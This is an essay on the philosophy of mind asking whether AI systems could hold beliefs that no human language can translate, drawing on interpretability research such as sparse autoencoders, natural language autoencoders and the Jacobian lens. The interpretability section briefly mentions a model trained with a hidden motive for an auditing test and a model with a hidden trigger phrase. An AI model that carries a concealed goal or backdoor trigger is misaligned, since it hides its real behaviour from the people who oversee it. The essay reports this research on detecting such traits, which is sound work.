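Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world but that it is still open whether they have beliefs. Beliefs and desires require each other, so they ask whether a model's behaviour is stable enough to count as pursuing goals. They describe experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. An early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the other role. They also consider the worry that a language model can only produce text, and answer that much human action also consists of producing text and that engineers have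 already connected a model to a robot arm. This worry has weakened further since 2024, as models increasingly run programs and carry out long tasks.

They take instability more seriously. A small change in the wording of a request can change what a model does, which makes it hard to attribute a single set of goals to it. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or perhaps the model always has the same goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it does not believe. A single effect is therefore not enough to establish an alien belief. If a model's state for K changed its advice in one conversation but had no effect when a user rephrased the question, that state would be a poor candidate for a belief.

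*AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are built around a language model and also store representations in ordinary language. On Lewis's version of functionalism, beliefs are whatever states play the role that common sense gives to beliefs. Language agents seem to have beliefs in this sense, because their designers made the stored representations play roughly that role. A functionalist who instead takes the role from scientific psychology might deny that they have beliefs, since their internal workings are so unlike those of people. But a belief stored as an English sentence is easy to translate, so an untranslatable one would have to be in the activity of the underlying network and affect what the agent did with its stored sentences.

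Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look inside the network. They ask whether a model internally marks some claims as true and others as false, and uses these marks in deciding what to write. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
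- Coherence: the marks fit together logically, and rephrasing a claim does not change its mark.
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way across different subjects.
- Use: the marks help to determine the output in a way that suits beliefs.

A probe's accuracy alone is not enough to show that it has found a belief. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences without negations, and the probes seemed to identify which sentences a model took to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

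Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with an imaginary model that has to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and the model then recommends the newspaper, this is some evidence that the representation was working as a belief.

An alien belief could meet the standard of use, but its accuracy would be hard to test, because researchers need to know the right answers in advance. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer should still give "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. However, these tests start from sentences, and no sentence expresses the belief that a tank is K. Uniformity might help. If a model marked truth in the same way for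 every subject, researchers could learn to recognise the mark from ordinary sentences and then look for it on a state they could not translate.

Herrmann and Levinstein also want their standards to pick out representations that are useful to researchers. They say a representation that played the role of a belief would not count if people could not easily interpret or measure it. This resembles Davidson's conclusion but has a different basis. They present uniformity as a pragmatic requirement and allow that a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way and still, in some sense, have beliefs. A realist can accept the standards as advice on what to look for first, but researchers who followed them strictly would set aside an untranslatable belief even if they found one.

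Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think we can tell whether a model has beliefs without looking inside it. They start from the observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions about a subject knows things about it, and that anything that knows something also believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions involve intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent, with beliefs and desires. A sceptic will deny that it understands the question, and much of the book defends this starting point. They are far more confident of it than of any philosophical theory they use to answer objections.

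This argument cannot directly show that a system has an alien belief, because it starts from answers that people understand. People could not tell that a system had correctly answered a question about K unless they understood the question themselves. But if the argument works, it shows that the system has a great many ordinary beliefs. The only remaining question would be whether its representation of K interacts with them as beliefs do.

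The argument also makes one of Cappelen and Dever's claims about alien content harder to defend. Their chapter on the subject repeats their earlier paper's suggestion that interpretation might fail because AI systems lack real beliefs and desires. If ChatGPT has both, as the rest of the book maintains, interpreters can apply Davidson's method to it, and a failure to translate its belief about K would be one of the local failures he allowed for.

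## Recognising alien content without translating it

The brewery's staff say that their new system believes something about tank 4 that nobody can put into words. Davidson would ask how they could know this. If they have reasons to call the state a belief, they have already started to interpret the system, and perhaps they just haven't finished. Otherwise, they have found only a mechanism that affects the stirrer.

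Ellis explains that, on Davidson's view, anyone who attributes a belief must fit it into a rational and consistent account of everything the subject says and does. Calling a state a belief therefore already involves interpreting it. Goldberg quotes Davidson as also claiming that a suitably equipped observer could find out everything there is to a speaker's meaning. It seems to follow that nobody could ever discover an untranslatable belief, because whenever an attempt to translate failed, either more work would produce a translation or there was nothing to translate.

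This argument assumes that nobody can have grounds for thinking something has a meaning without being able to say what it means, but people often have such grounds. Pierucci and colleagues mention sperm whales, whose calls vary in rhythm, tempo and ornamentation with context, although much of what the calls communicate is unknown. An interpretationist can reply that biologists take the calls to be communication only because they already understand some of what whales do. That is probably true, but then a partial understanding of an animal can be a reason to think its calls have meanings nobody has worked out. It is harder to say whether anything could be a reason to think that nobody *could* work them out.

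### The pet rock

Realists also need a way to rule out bad claims about content. If content does not depend on interpretation, people might claim to find it anywhere. Cappelen and Dever imagine that Alex claims his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions and makes no sense as a speaker. Alex replies that she is applying theories about humans to a rock. He says that rocks get their contents in another way, and that the cluster of quartz crystals on this rock's upper left side makes it say that it's snowing.

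Beth can't refute Alex with the usual tests, because he has declared them all irrelevant. Cappelen and Dever think he must still explain why quartz crystals should produce *content*. They compare content with a recession. Creatures without banks, jobs or money could still have a recession if they bartered less, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth. But it would make no sense to say that their recession consists in everyone needing a haircut. Similarly, if content consists of truth conditions, whatever gives a state its content must help to explain why the state is true in some situations and false in others. A system's different reactions to different situations might help to explain this, but the quartz crystals don't, because they stay where they are whatever the weather.

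The data-mining system can pass this check. Its category is strange, but the system applies it to patients and birds and can be right or wrong about each one. Cappelen and Dever concede that the check doesn't help when a system's contents may not be truth conditions. In that case, they suggest looking at what contents are for.

Cappelen and Dever give the example of an AI that guides the global economy. Someone proposes that its outputs stand for probability distributions over sets of strategies in certain games, and that they get these contents from games the AI simulates and from how stock markets usually react to the outputs. Cappelen and Dever say that the point of contents is to let us judge whether actions, and the steps from one state to the next, are rational. The AI may not act or reason as people do, but its designers judge it by how well it guides the economy and organises itself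 to spot opportunities. If interpreting its outputs as these probability distributions makes the best sense of the AI by those standards, it is reasonable to call the distributions contents.

Davidson's interpreter also tries to make the best sense of a subject, so an interpretationist might regard the proposal as her own view with a looser standard of rationality. A realist can instead use it to decide which theories of content are credible, while denying that anyone's assessment gives a state its content. In the brewery, the claim that a state is sometimes false helps explain why some batches spoil. In Alex's case there is nothing comparable to explain, because nothing the rock does goes better or worse depending on whether it's snowing.

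Cappelen and Dever add that if a system had nothing like action or the use of evidence, people could look for a still more general role for content to play, but they do not say what that role would be. Without such a role, it would be hard to explain why the system was a better candidate for having content than the rock.

### Finding a state before knowing what it means

Pierucci and colleagues give the realist's answer to Davidson by separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified an internal state when they can locate it, measure it, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. Before they can interpret it, they can refer to it by a number or coordinates, as astronomers can catalogue an object before they know what it is. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several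 sciences understand representation, also uses "internal state" for a measured state that may or may not be a representation.

Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for states with three properties. The state recurs across a defined range of contexts, changing it affects the system's computation or behaviour, and attempts to describe what it represents give weak or unstable results even though the state itself is stable. Researchers would ask what the state means only after showing that it is stable and has such effects.

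At each step, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers. Researchers usually look for states as directions, which are ways of raising some of these numbers and lowering others in fixed proportions. One way to find a direction is to train a probe on labelled examples, as researchers did to recover the Othello board, but nobody can supply such examples for K.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, explain that they rely on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. An autoencoder is a second network that learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂, …, dₘ and tries to rebuild each pattern of activity x from a few of them:

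x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each z is the strength of one feature, and most are zero for any given input. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and, in the standard version, for activating features too strongly overall. For one layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders that represented 2,304 numbers using 73,728 features.

To find out what a feature does, researchers can remove it, which is called ablation, or make it stronger or weaker, which is called steering. Pierucci and colleagues express the test for steering as

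P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)).

Z is the state, Y is some later effect, and "do" means the experimenters set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. In ablation they set Z to a reference value. This need not be zero, because zero can still represent something, just as 0°C is still a temperature.

Almost any large change can disrupt a network, so researchers have to compare the effect of their chosen change with the effects of equally large changes in random directions, using the same inputs. They should also choose the state and the effect using one set of data and test them on another, because someone who tries thousands of combinations will find some striking ones by chance.

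A state may have an effect that nobody would have thought to look for. Pierucci and colleagues imagine one that makes the first and fifteenth words of an output more likely to contain the letter *a*. This would be an odd thing for a model to control, but not an alien one, because the description is complete. They also imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "An expectation that turns out to be wrong" fits all of these, but the model might be grouping them by something more exact. If so, the English phrase would predict the feature's activity fairly well without translating it.

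### What the programme leaves out

A state could have all three properties and represent nothing. Suppose a state in a network keeps the numbers the network computes during a task from growing too large. It recurs whenever the network does the task, performance on the task collapses without it, and no English phrase predicts its rises and falls. The state might still only help the computation run, as oil helps an engine run, without representing anything.

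Pierucci and colleagues require a representation to track some regularity. But a state may track many regularities at once, and they don't say which one is its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) presents this as a question for a theory of content, which has to explain why something represents cats and not dogs or cat-shaped things.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, get closer with three tests adapted from Jacqueline Harding. For a pattern of activity to represent a property Z, it must carry information about Z, and the model must use that information. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent, so if researchers copy the activity from an input that has Z into the processing of one that lacks it, the model should become more likely to treat the second input as having Z.

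Every test for whether a state represents K mentions K, so researchers who have no concept of K can't begin by sorting inputs into those that have it and those that lack it. If they sort the inputs by whether the state is active, they will never find a case in which the state is wrong. They need some evidence about K that doesn't come from the state, such as which batches of beer spoiled.

### Five findings that would support an alien belief

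Evidence for an alien belief would have to include what Pierucci and colleagues look for, but it would also have to show that the state has a content and works as a belief. Five findings would together make a good case:

1. **A stable state.** It recurs across different inputs, and researchers find it again when they repeat the search or use another method.
2. **Causal use.** Changing the state has specific effects on what the system does, and much larger ones than control changes have.
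3. **A content-fixing relation.** The state stands in the relation to some condition that a named theory says is enough for content.
4. **Failure of translation.** People who have made a real effort to learn the concept, with examples, feedback and instruments, still can't apply a word for it to new cases.
5. **A belief's role.** The state contributes to many inferences, and guides action together with the system's aims and other beliefs.

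The researchers have to name a theory of content because the theories can disagree about the same state, as they did about the frog and the fermentation tank. Each would require something different:

| Theory | What researchers would have to show | Where they might look |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | During learning, the state came to carry the information that K was present | Records of training |
| Fodor | Other things activate the state only because K does, and not the other way round | Experiments that break one causal link at a time |
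| Neander | Training shaped the state to respond to K | Copies of the network saved during training |
| Millikan | In training, the behaviour that the state produces succeeded because K held | Trials of the same behaviour with and without K |
| Shea | The state's correlation with K explains the system's success more directly than its other correlations do | Comparisons between K and rival conditions |
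| Gładziejewski and Miłkowski | Relations among internal states match relations in the world, and success depends on the match | Experiments that distort the internal relations by measured amounts |

Landau and Keren similarly ask anyone who claims that AI models represent reality to identify the states that carry content, explain how these states contribute to success and failure, and describe their causal role inside the model.

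It is hard to show both what fixes a state's content and that nobody can translate it. If researchers could detect K whenever they liked, they would probably soon have a word for it. They would instead have to show that *some* condition fixes the content without finding out which. The brewery's staff could slow the stirrer in a thousand tanks, whether or not the state R was active. Suppose this saved some batches and not others, and R's activity predicted which ones much better than anything the staff could measure. On Millikan's theory, this would be evidence that R had a content and was sometimes false. But the condition might still turn out to be an ordinary one, such as fragile yeast cells.

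An interpretationist will object that this evidence is only as good as the theory of content behind it, which she rejects. The realist can reply that we can first test the theory on familiar cases. Scientists calibrate radiocarbon dating on wood whose age they know from tree rings, then use it to date objects of unknown age. Similarly, if a theory gives the right contents for animals, people and the states of AI systems that we already understand, we have a reason to trust it about K. This seems the right approach, but philosophers still disagree about what frogs represent, so they do not yet have a well-tested theory to apply to K.

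### State 611

Suppose a railway company trains a network to predict, from recordings of two wheel bearings, which one will fail first. The network gets 88 per cent of new pairs right. Researchers find an internal state that recurs across many recordings and call it state 611. When they ablate it, accuracy falls to 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. When they ablate random directions of the same size, accuracy averages 86 per cent.

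Cost of ablating state 611: 88 − 48 = 40 points

Cost of ablating a random direction: 88 − 86 = 2 points

This is strong evidence that the network uses state 611, but it does not show what the state represents.

The researchers then try to describe it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out one procedure for doing this with features in language models. Researchers record the feature's activity on fragments of text, show a language model five of the twenty fragments that activate it most, and ask the model to explain when the feature is active. A second model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity on ten other fragments, five that activate it strongly and five chosen at random. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted activity p and the actual activity a:

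r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activity, and a score near 0 means that they are no help. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) applies the same kind of test to image networks, using 10,000 unseen inputs.

The best English description of state 611 is "a rising whine with an irregular knock", which scores 0.55 on recordings the researchers held back. Since 0.55² is about 0.30, the description accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the state's activity. Someone might therefore suspect that the state has a content nobody can express.

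The researchers now try to teach forty mechanics to recognise the state. The mechanics listen to 500 recordings, guess how active the state is for each, and are then told the right answer. They start calling the quality they are listening for "morl". A month later they rate 300 new recordings without access to the network. Their average ratings correlate with the state's activity at 0.90, so they now account for 81 per cent of the variation.

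The 0.90 refutes the claim that the content of state 611 is untranslatable in principle. Nobody could express untranslatable content even with new words and unlimited study, but the mechanics expressed this content with one new word and a month of practice. They can't have memorised the answers, because the recordings were new. They also aren't deferring to the machine, as people did with "gloobish", because they could still say which bearings were morl if the network broke down.

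The mechanics may not be able to define "morl" in older words. If they can't, the state had a content that no English expression had, but it stopped being alien once they learned the word.

It would be a mistake to treat the gap between 0.90 and 1 as untranslatable content, because state 611, like any representation, can be wrong. If its activity correlates at only 0.92 with the condition it represents, a mechanic who recognised that condition perfectly would also score 0.92. To score higher, she would have to copy some of the network's mistakes.

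The mechanics may instead have learned to hear something else that usually accompanies the condition. The researchers could look for recordings in which only one of the two is present, and use them to correct the mechanics. But the possibility of such a mistake doesn't support the claim that people could never learn the concept, since the same possibility arises whenever a child learns a word.

### Other reasons why a description might fail

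If the mechanics had made no progress and the best score had stayed at 0.55, alien content would have been only one possible explanation.

Much of the state's activity might be noise from accidents of the recording that don't affect the network's decision. If only 30 per cent of the variation were related to what the state represents, even a perfect description of its content would score at most √0.30, or about 0.55. The researchers could check this by removing only the activity that the description fails to predict. If the network performed just as well without that activity, the description would have missed no important content.

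The sparse autoencoder might also have created the difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that anyone who uses one assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. If a network represents something in another way, the autoencoder may cut it into pieces that make no sense separately.

Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. The autoencoders accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three of the four types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. On real language models, the researchers used an automated test of how well a language model could describe an autoencoder's features. Autoencoders with some parts close to their random starting values scored 0.87, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained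 and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar failure for language models with random weights. How well a feature can be described is therefore weak evidence of whether it is real, and also of whether it is alien.

Repeating the search helps to exclude artefacts, because a feature that appears in one run but not the next is a poor candidate for an alien concept. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, the autoencoders shared only 30 per cent of their features.

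A feature can also be hard to describe because it mixes several ordinary ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the activity of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders, but some rarely did. These unstable features had little effect individually, yet together they covered much the same region of the model's activity each time. The autoencoders had apparently divided the same region differently. If state 611 combined the sound of dry grease with the sound of a cracked ring, no single description would fit it well, although any mechanic could describe both sounds.

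Or the describer might be bad at the job. Five examples are not many, and the strongest ones may be unusual. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently descriptions of the same features scored when one part of the procedure was changed at a time. On its scale, 1 means the differences between features stay the same and 0 means no consistency. For correlation scores in two language models, rewording the description gave 0.86 and 0.93, using another model to write it gave 0.57 and 0.44, and choosing a new random sample of examples gave −0.02 and −0.05.

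These results are awkward for Pierucci and colleagues, who treat weak or unstable descriptions as one sign of an alien representation, because ordinary features can also get unstable scores with present methods. For this sign to count, researchers would have to show that a candidate was much harder to describe than other features, using the same examples and the same describers.

The score itself can also be misleading. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined tests on Neuronpedia, a website that stores features and their explanations. In these tests, language models judged whether the marked words in a passage fitted an explanation. By Chen's reconstruction, the models scored 0.838, while answering yes whenever the middle word was marked, regardless of the explanation, scored 0.979. Chen recommends comparing every score with the best score possible from a rule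 that doesn't use the explanation, and with the score for a shuffled explanation. On passages without the positional clue, one scorer achieved a correlation of 0.331 using the right explanations and 0.013 using shuffled ones. The railway's 0.55 would likewise mean little if a description of some unrelated state scored nearly as high.

### Searching with human labels

Researchers also tend to look for things they can already name. Probes need human labels, and other methods compare a model's activity with a fixed list of human concepts or begin with a description of a character trait. Pierucci and colleagues call the result a Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi's question of why we see no sign of extraterrestrials. A network could represent things in a vast number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar ones. This may be because networks contain mostly familiar concepts,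 or because researchers have mostly searched for those. Even sparse autoencoders do not remove the bias towards familiar concepts, because researchers often judge them by whether people can label the features they find.

Because of this bias, the shortage of alien findings is only weak evidence that there are no alien concepts, but the bias is not evidence that there are any. A fairer survey would choose states by how much they affect the system, before anyone tried to describe them, and then report how many could not be described. It would also have to count the ones that people could learn from examples, as the mechanics learned "morl".

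### When failure to learn would count

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the conjecture that people can understand what matters to the behaviour of such systems, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids, "explanatory optimism". The strong version says people can understand everything important to a system's behaviour, and the weak version says they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, but they think research on understanding neural networks has little hope unless at least the weak one is. A single alien belief could refute the strong version without refuting the weak one.

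No experiment could show directly that unlimited study would fail, but repeated failure could be informative if the same teaching methods worked for other states. Suppose the mechanics learned nineteen states about as complex as state 611, but neither they nor any later group managed to learn state 611 in ten years. It would then be unreasonable to say that they just hadn't tried. An interpretationist who insisted that a translation must exist would be relying on her theory rather than on the evidence.

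The researchers would still have shown only that people can't learn the concept by the methods they had tried. If recognising the condition meant comparing ten thousand details at once, for example, limited memory would explain the failure. To support the claim that the content is untranslatable in principle, the researchers would have to find an obstacle that no amount of memory, time or teaching could remove.

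## What interpretability research has found so far

One way to look for content that nobody can express is to put a model's internal states into words and see what is left over. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has built a tool that tries to do this. The tool captures a great deal, but its successes and failures are hard to interpret.

### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two modified copies of a model. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation, which is the list of numbers that the model has computed at some point in a text, and writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that leads to a close match,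 and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer. Unlike probes, which are limited by their need for human labels, the method does not require anyone to say what an activation represents.

The score for a reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on passages paired with another Claude model's guesses about what a reader predicting the next words would have in mind. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

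Language may be able to express some or all of the missing 20 to 40 per cent. The scores were still improving, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training added about the same amount. The text was also limited to fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a longer description might have captured more.

The score also measures how much of the vehicle the text recovers, not how much of the content. Suppose the text recovers 70 of an activation's 100 units of variance, and the missing 30 are left over from earlier calculations and don't affect anything the model does later. For another activation, the text might recover 98 units but miss 2 that an important decision depends on. The second text would score much higher, even though it is the only one that leaves out something that matters.

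The two copies might have developed a private code, so a high score does not show that the text is a translation either. In some early experiments without the initial guesses, the text became garbled while the score rose. To check whether the finished systems were using a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was probably not relying on hidden patterns in the wording.

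But the explanations are often false. One explanation, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a passage's themes were right, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent about details.

Other researchers have tested how much the explanations depend on the initial guesses, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one version, they asked Claude to make its guesses false. The finished system scored 0.68, almost as high as the 0.70 of a system that started from ordinary guesses. Yet only 0.7 per cent of its claims about the passages were accurate, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary system, whose accuracy had fallen from 21 per cent during training.

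A false statement can still carry information in Dretske's sense. If a clerk always writes "Tuesday" for Monday and "Wednesday" for Tuesday, anyone who learns the habit can recover the right day. The reconstructor may have learned to read false explanations in a similar way. Or it may have relied mostly on a few accurate details. The explanations usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, and a system whose initial guesses covered only the end scored 0.67. In either case, a good reconstruction is weak evidence that the explanation correctly describes what the activation represents.

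The initial guesses did not determine everything. When the researchers added the sentence "Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess, training soon removed it, presumably because a sentence that never changes gives the reconstructor no information. They also used a much smaller model than Anthropic's, and larger ones may be more accurate.

Experiments that change the model's behaviour are better evidence of translation. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation of its activation suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activation. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, they changed "reward"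 to "penalty" in an explanation of a prompt that offered a reward for even numbers, and the model gave odd numbers more often. The edited word did not name the answer, so the edit seems to have changed how the model interpreted the prompt.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an automated investigator had to discover why a model behaved oddly. The model's trainers had given it a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the autoencoders' explanations and less than 3 per cent of the time without them. The explanations therefore conveyed something true that the researchers could check. But people had invented the motive and described it in English, so the test provides little evidence about contents that people lack words for.

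Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that some information in a model may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a model with a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes it behave differently. The model may be unable to report the trigger even though other methods can detect it. This would limit what the model can say about itself, but people could still describe the trigger, which might be an ordinary English phrase.

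### The part of a model that is tied to words

Another group at Anthropic has looked for the states that a model can readily talk about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to an activation would affect the chance that the model says a particular word, immediately or later in the text. The group averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to find what a state disposes the model to say in general, rather than in one context.

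At a given layer, the direction for a word w is

v_w = Jᵀu_w,

where u_w is the list of numbers that the model uses to score w at its final step. J is the average rate at which the final activation changes when the activation at the given layer changes. Each direction belongs to one token in the model's vocabulary. Only a few are strongly active at a time, typically around 25, and Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that such small combinations can produce the J-space.

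When a model completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active partway through, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replace it with the direction for "ant", the model's answer changes from 8 to 6. Across 50 such problems, this kind of replacement produced the expected new answer 54 per cent of the time in one Claude model and 70 per cent in two larger ones.

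The J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. To test whether this small share was especially important, Gurnee and colleagues first identified each unspoken concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations over prompts that implied the same concept, such as China, in different ways, and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split the result into a part made up of word directions and a remainder, and replaced each part with the corresponding part from another concept.

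| What the researchers exchanged | Share of the concept's variance | How often the answer changed as expected |
|---|---|---|
| The part made up of word directions | About 10–15% | 61% |
| The remainder | About 85–90% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant word directions held fixed | About 85–90% | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect disappeared when the word directions could not change. It had apparently worked by activating them at a later layer.

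Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this over a wide range of layers, the model almost completely lost the ability to solve problems like the one about the spider. It could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before, but it did much worse at translating, summarising and writing sonnets.

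A model can also use the same information for one task but not for another. Researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model therefore had information about the language that did not depend on the replaced direction, but it did not use that information to answer the question.

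In language models, the internal states tied to words are available for many inferences and for report, as beliefs are, while many of the other states seem to serve particular tasks. This resembles Stich's distinction between beliefs and the states that merely help to produce them. If the pattern holds generally, a state that people cannot translate is more likely to resemble a stored rule of grammar than a belief. The finding is the best experimental evidence so far against untranslatable beliefs in language models.

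The method may partly determine the result, because the lens finds only directions that correspond to words. It would miss a state that the model used just as flexibly but that favoured no particular word. The test in the table above partly answers this worry, since it could have shown that the remainder mattered more. But the researchers had to choose prompts that implied the same concept, so they tested only concepts they could name. Even if the remainder of the model's representation of China does little on its own, a representation with no name might do more. Removing the word directions would not reveal such a representation either, unless the tasks happened to depend on it.

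Some evidence suggests that the lens misses part of what the model uses flexibly. Later parts of the network amplify word directions more strongly than random ones, which fits the idea that many processes can read them. In some layers, though, they amplify certain sparse autoencoder features even more strongly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features may be closer to the model's real working representations. They also could not make sense of some of the lens's readouts, which might reflect noise, a concept without a one-word name, or something they failed to recognise. Unreadable states that prove stable would be natural candidates for a teaching experiment like the one the mechanics went through with "morl".

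Even a readable state might have unfamiliar content. The lens shows which words a state tends to produce, but we need a theory of content to determine whether the state means what those words mean. Several word directions may also combine. After a model had read only the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". The model might have been representing the sea in general, or something more exact that English can only approximate with a list. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a list does not show how the model combines the items, just as "spider", "legs" and "eight" do not specify that a spider has eight legs.

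Language models may also favour word-like states because they can produce only words. Gurnee and colleagues predict that a model able to generate images might develop a visual part of its workspace. If they are right, we can infer little from their results about a system like the brewery's first controller, which slowed a stirrer and did not have to produce words.

### Learning a machine's concepts

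Systems that did not learn from human writing are a harder test. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

Schut's team looked for directions in AlphaZero's activations that separated its chosen continuations from worse ones it had searched. They kept a direction only if another network could learn from positions that illustrated it, and if it seemed to capture something about AlphaZero's games that was missing from human ones. Four leading grandmasters tried to find the best moves in some of these positions, studied the moves AlphaZero had chosen, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than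 they had at the start.

The grandmasters learned from examples, without definitions, so any concept they acquired was translatable in principle. However, four players are a small sample, and choosing AlphaZero's move more often does not prove that a player has grasped AlphaZero's reason for it. The mechanics in the railway example faced a stricter test, because they had to match the state itself, including on recordings where it was inactive.

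Another limit of the study is that the grandmasters saw only concepts that another network could learn from examples. This was sensible for a study of teaching, but it means that the grandmasters' success does not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines sort the world into different concepts, and that new words would help them communicate. The researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let users control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

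These words show that a model can easily learn a new expression, but the concepts came from people. English can already express "a longer answer," for example. A test of alien content would instead have to start with a state in the machine and end with a word that people could use correctly without consulting the machine.

In later experiments on the same method, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain what their new words meant, then replaced each new word with its explanation to see whether the model behaved the same way. Some of the explanations worked, but the researchers also found what they called machine-only synonyms, ordinary words that people would see as unrelated to the new word but that have a similar effect on the model. The effect may be familiar, so a machine-only synonym is not an example of alien content. It is still a reason for caution about the Jacobian lens and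 natural language autoencoders, because a word that a model produces may not have its usual meaning.

AI systems have also made mathematical discoveries that people can check and restate. According to the Jacobian conjecture, a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. In 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. One can check such an example by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. A machine can therefore reach a result that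 people missed for decades and that fits easily into human language. But this doesn't show whether the internal states that led to the result can also be put into human language. Known discoveries may also be unrepresentative, because mathematicians would have trouble recognising a result that nobody could state.

### Agreement between models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models are converging on one representation of reality. They found that as language models got better, the way they arranged captions internally became more like the way vision models arranged the matching pictures. If different models come to represent the world in the same way as they improve, one might hope that they are also coming to represent it as people do.

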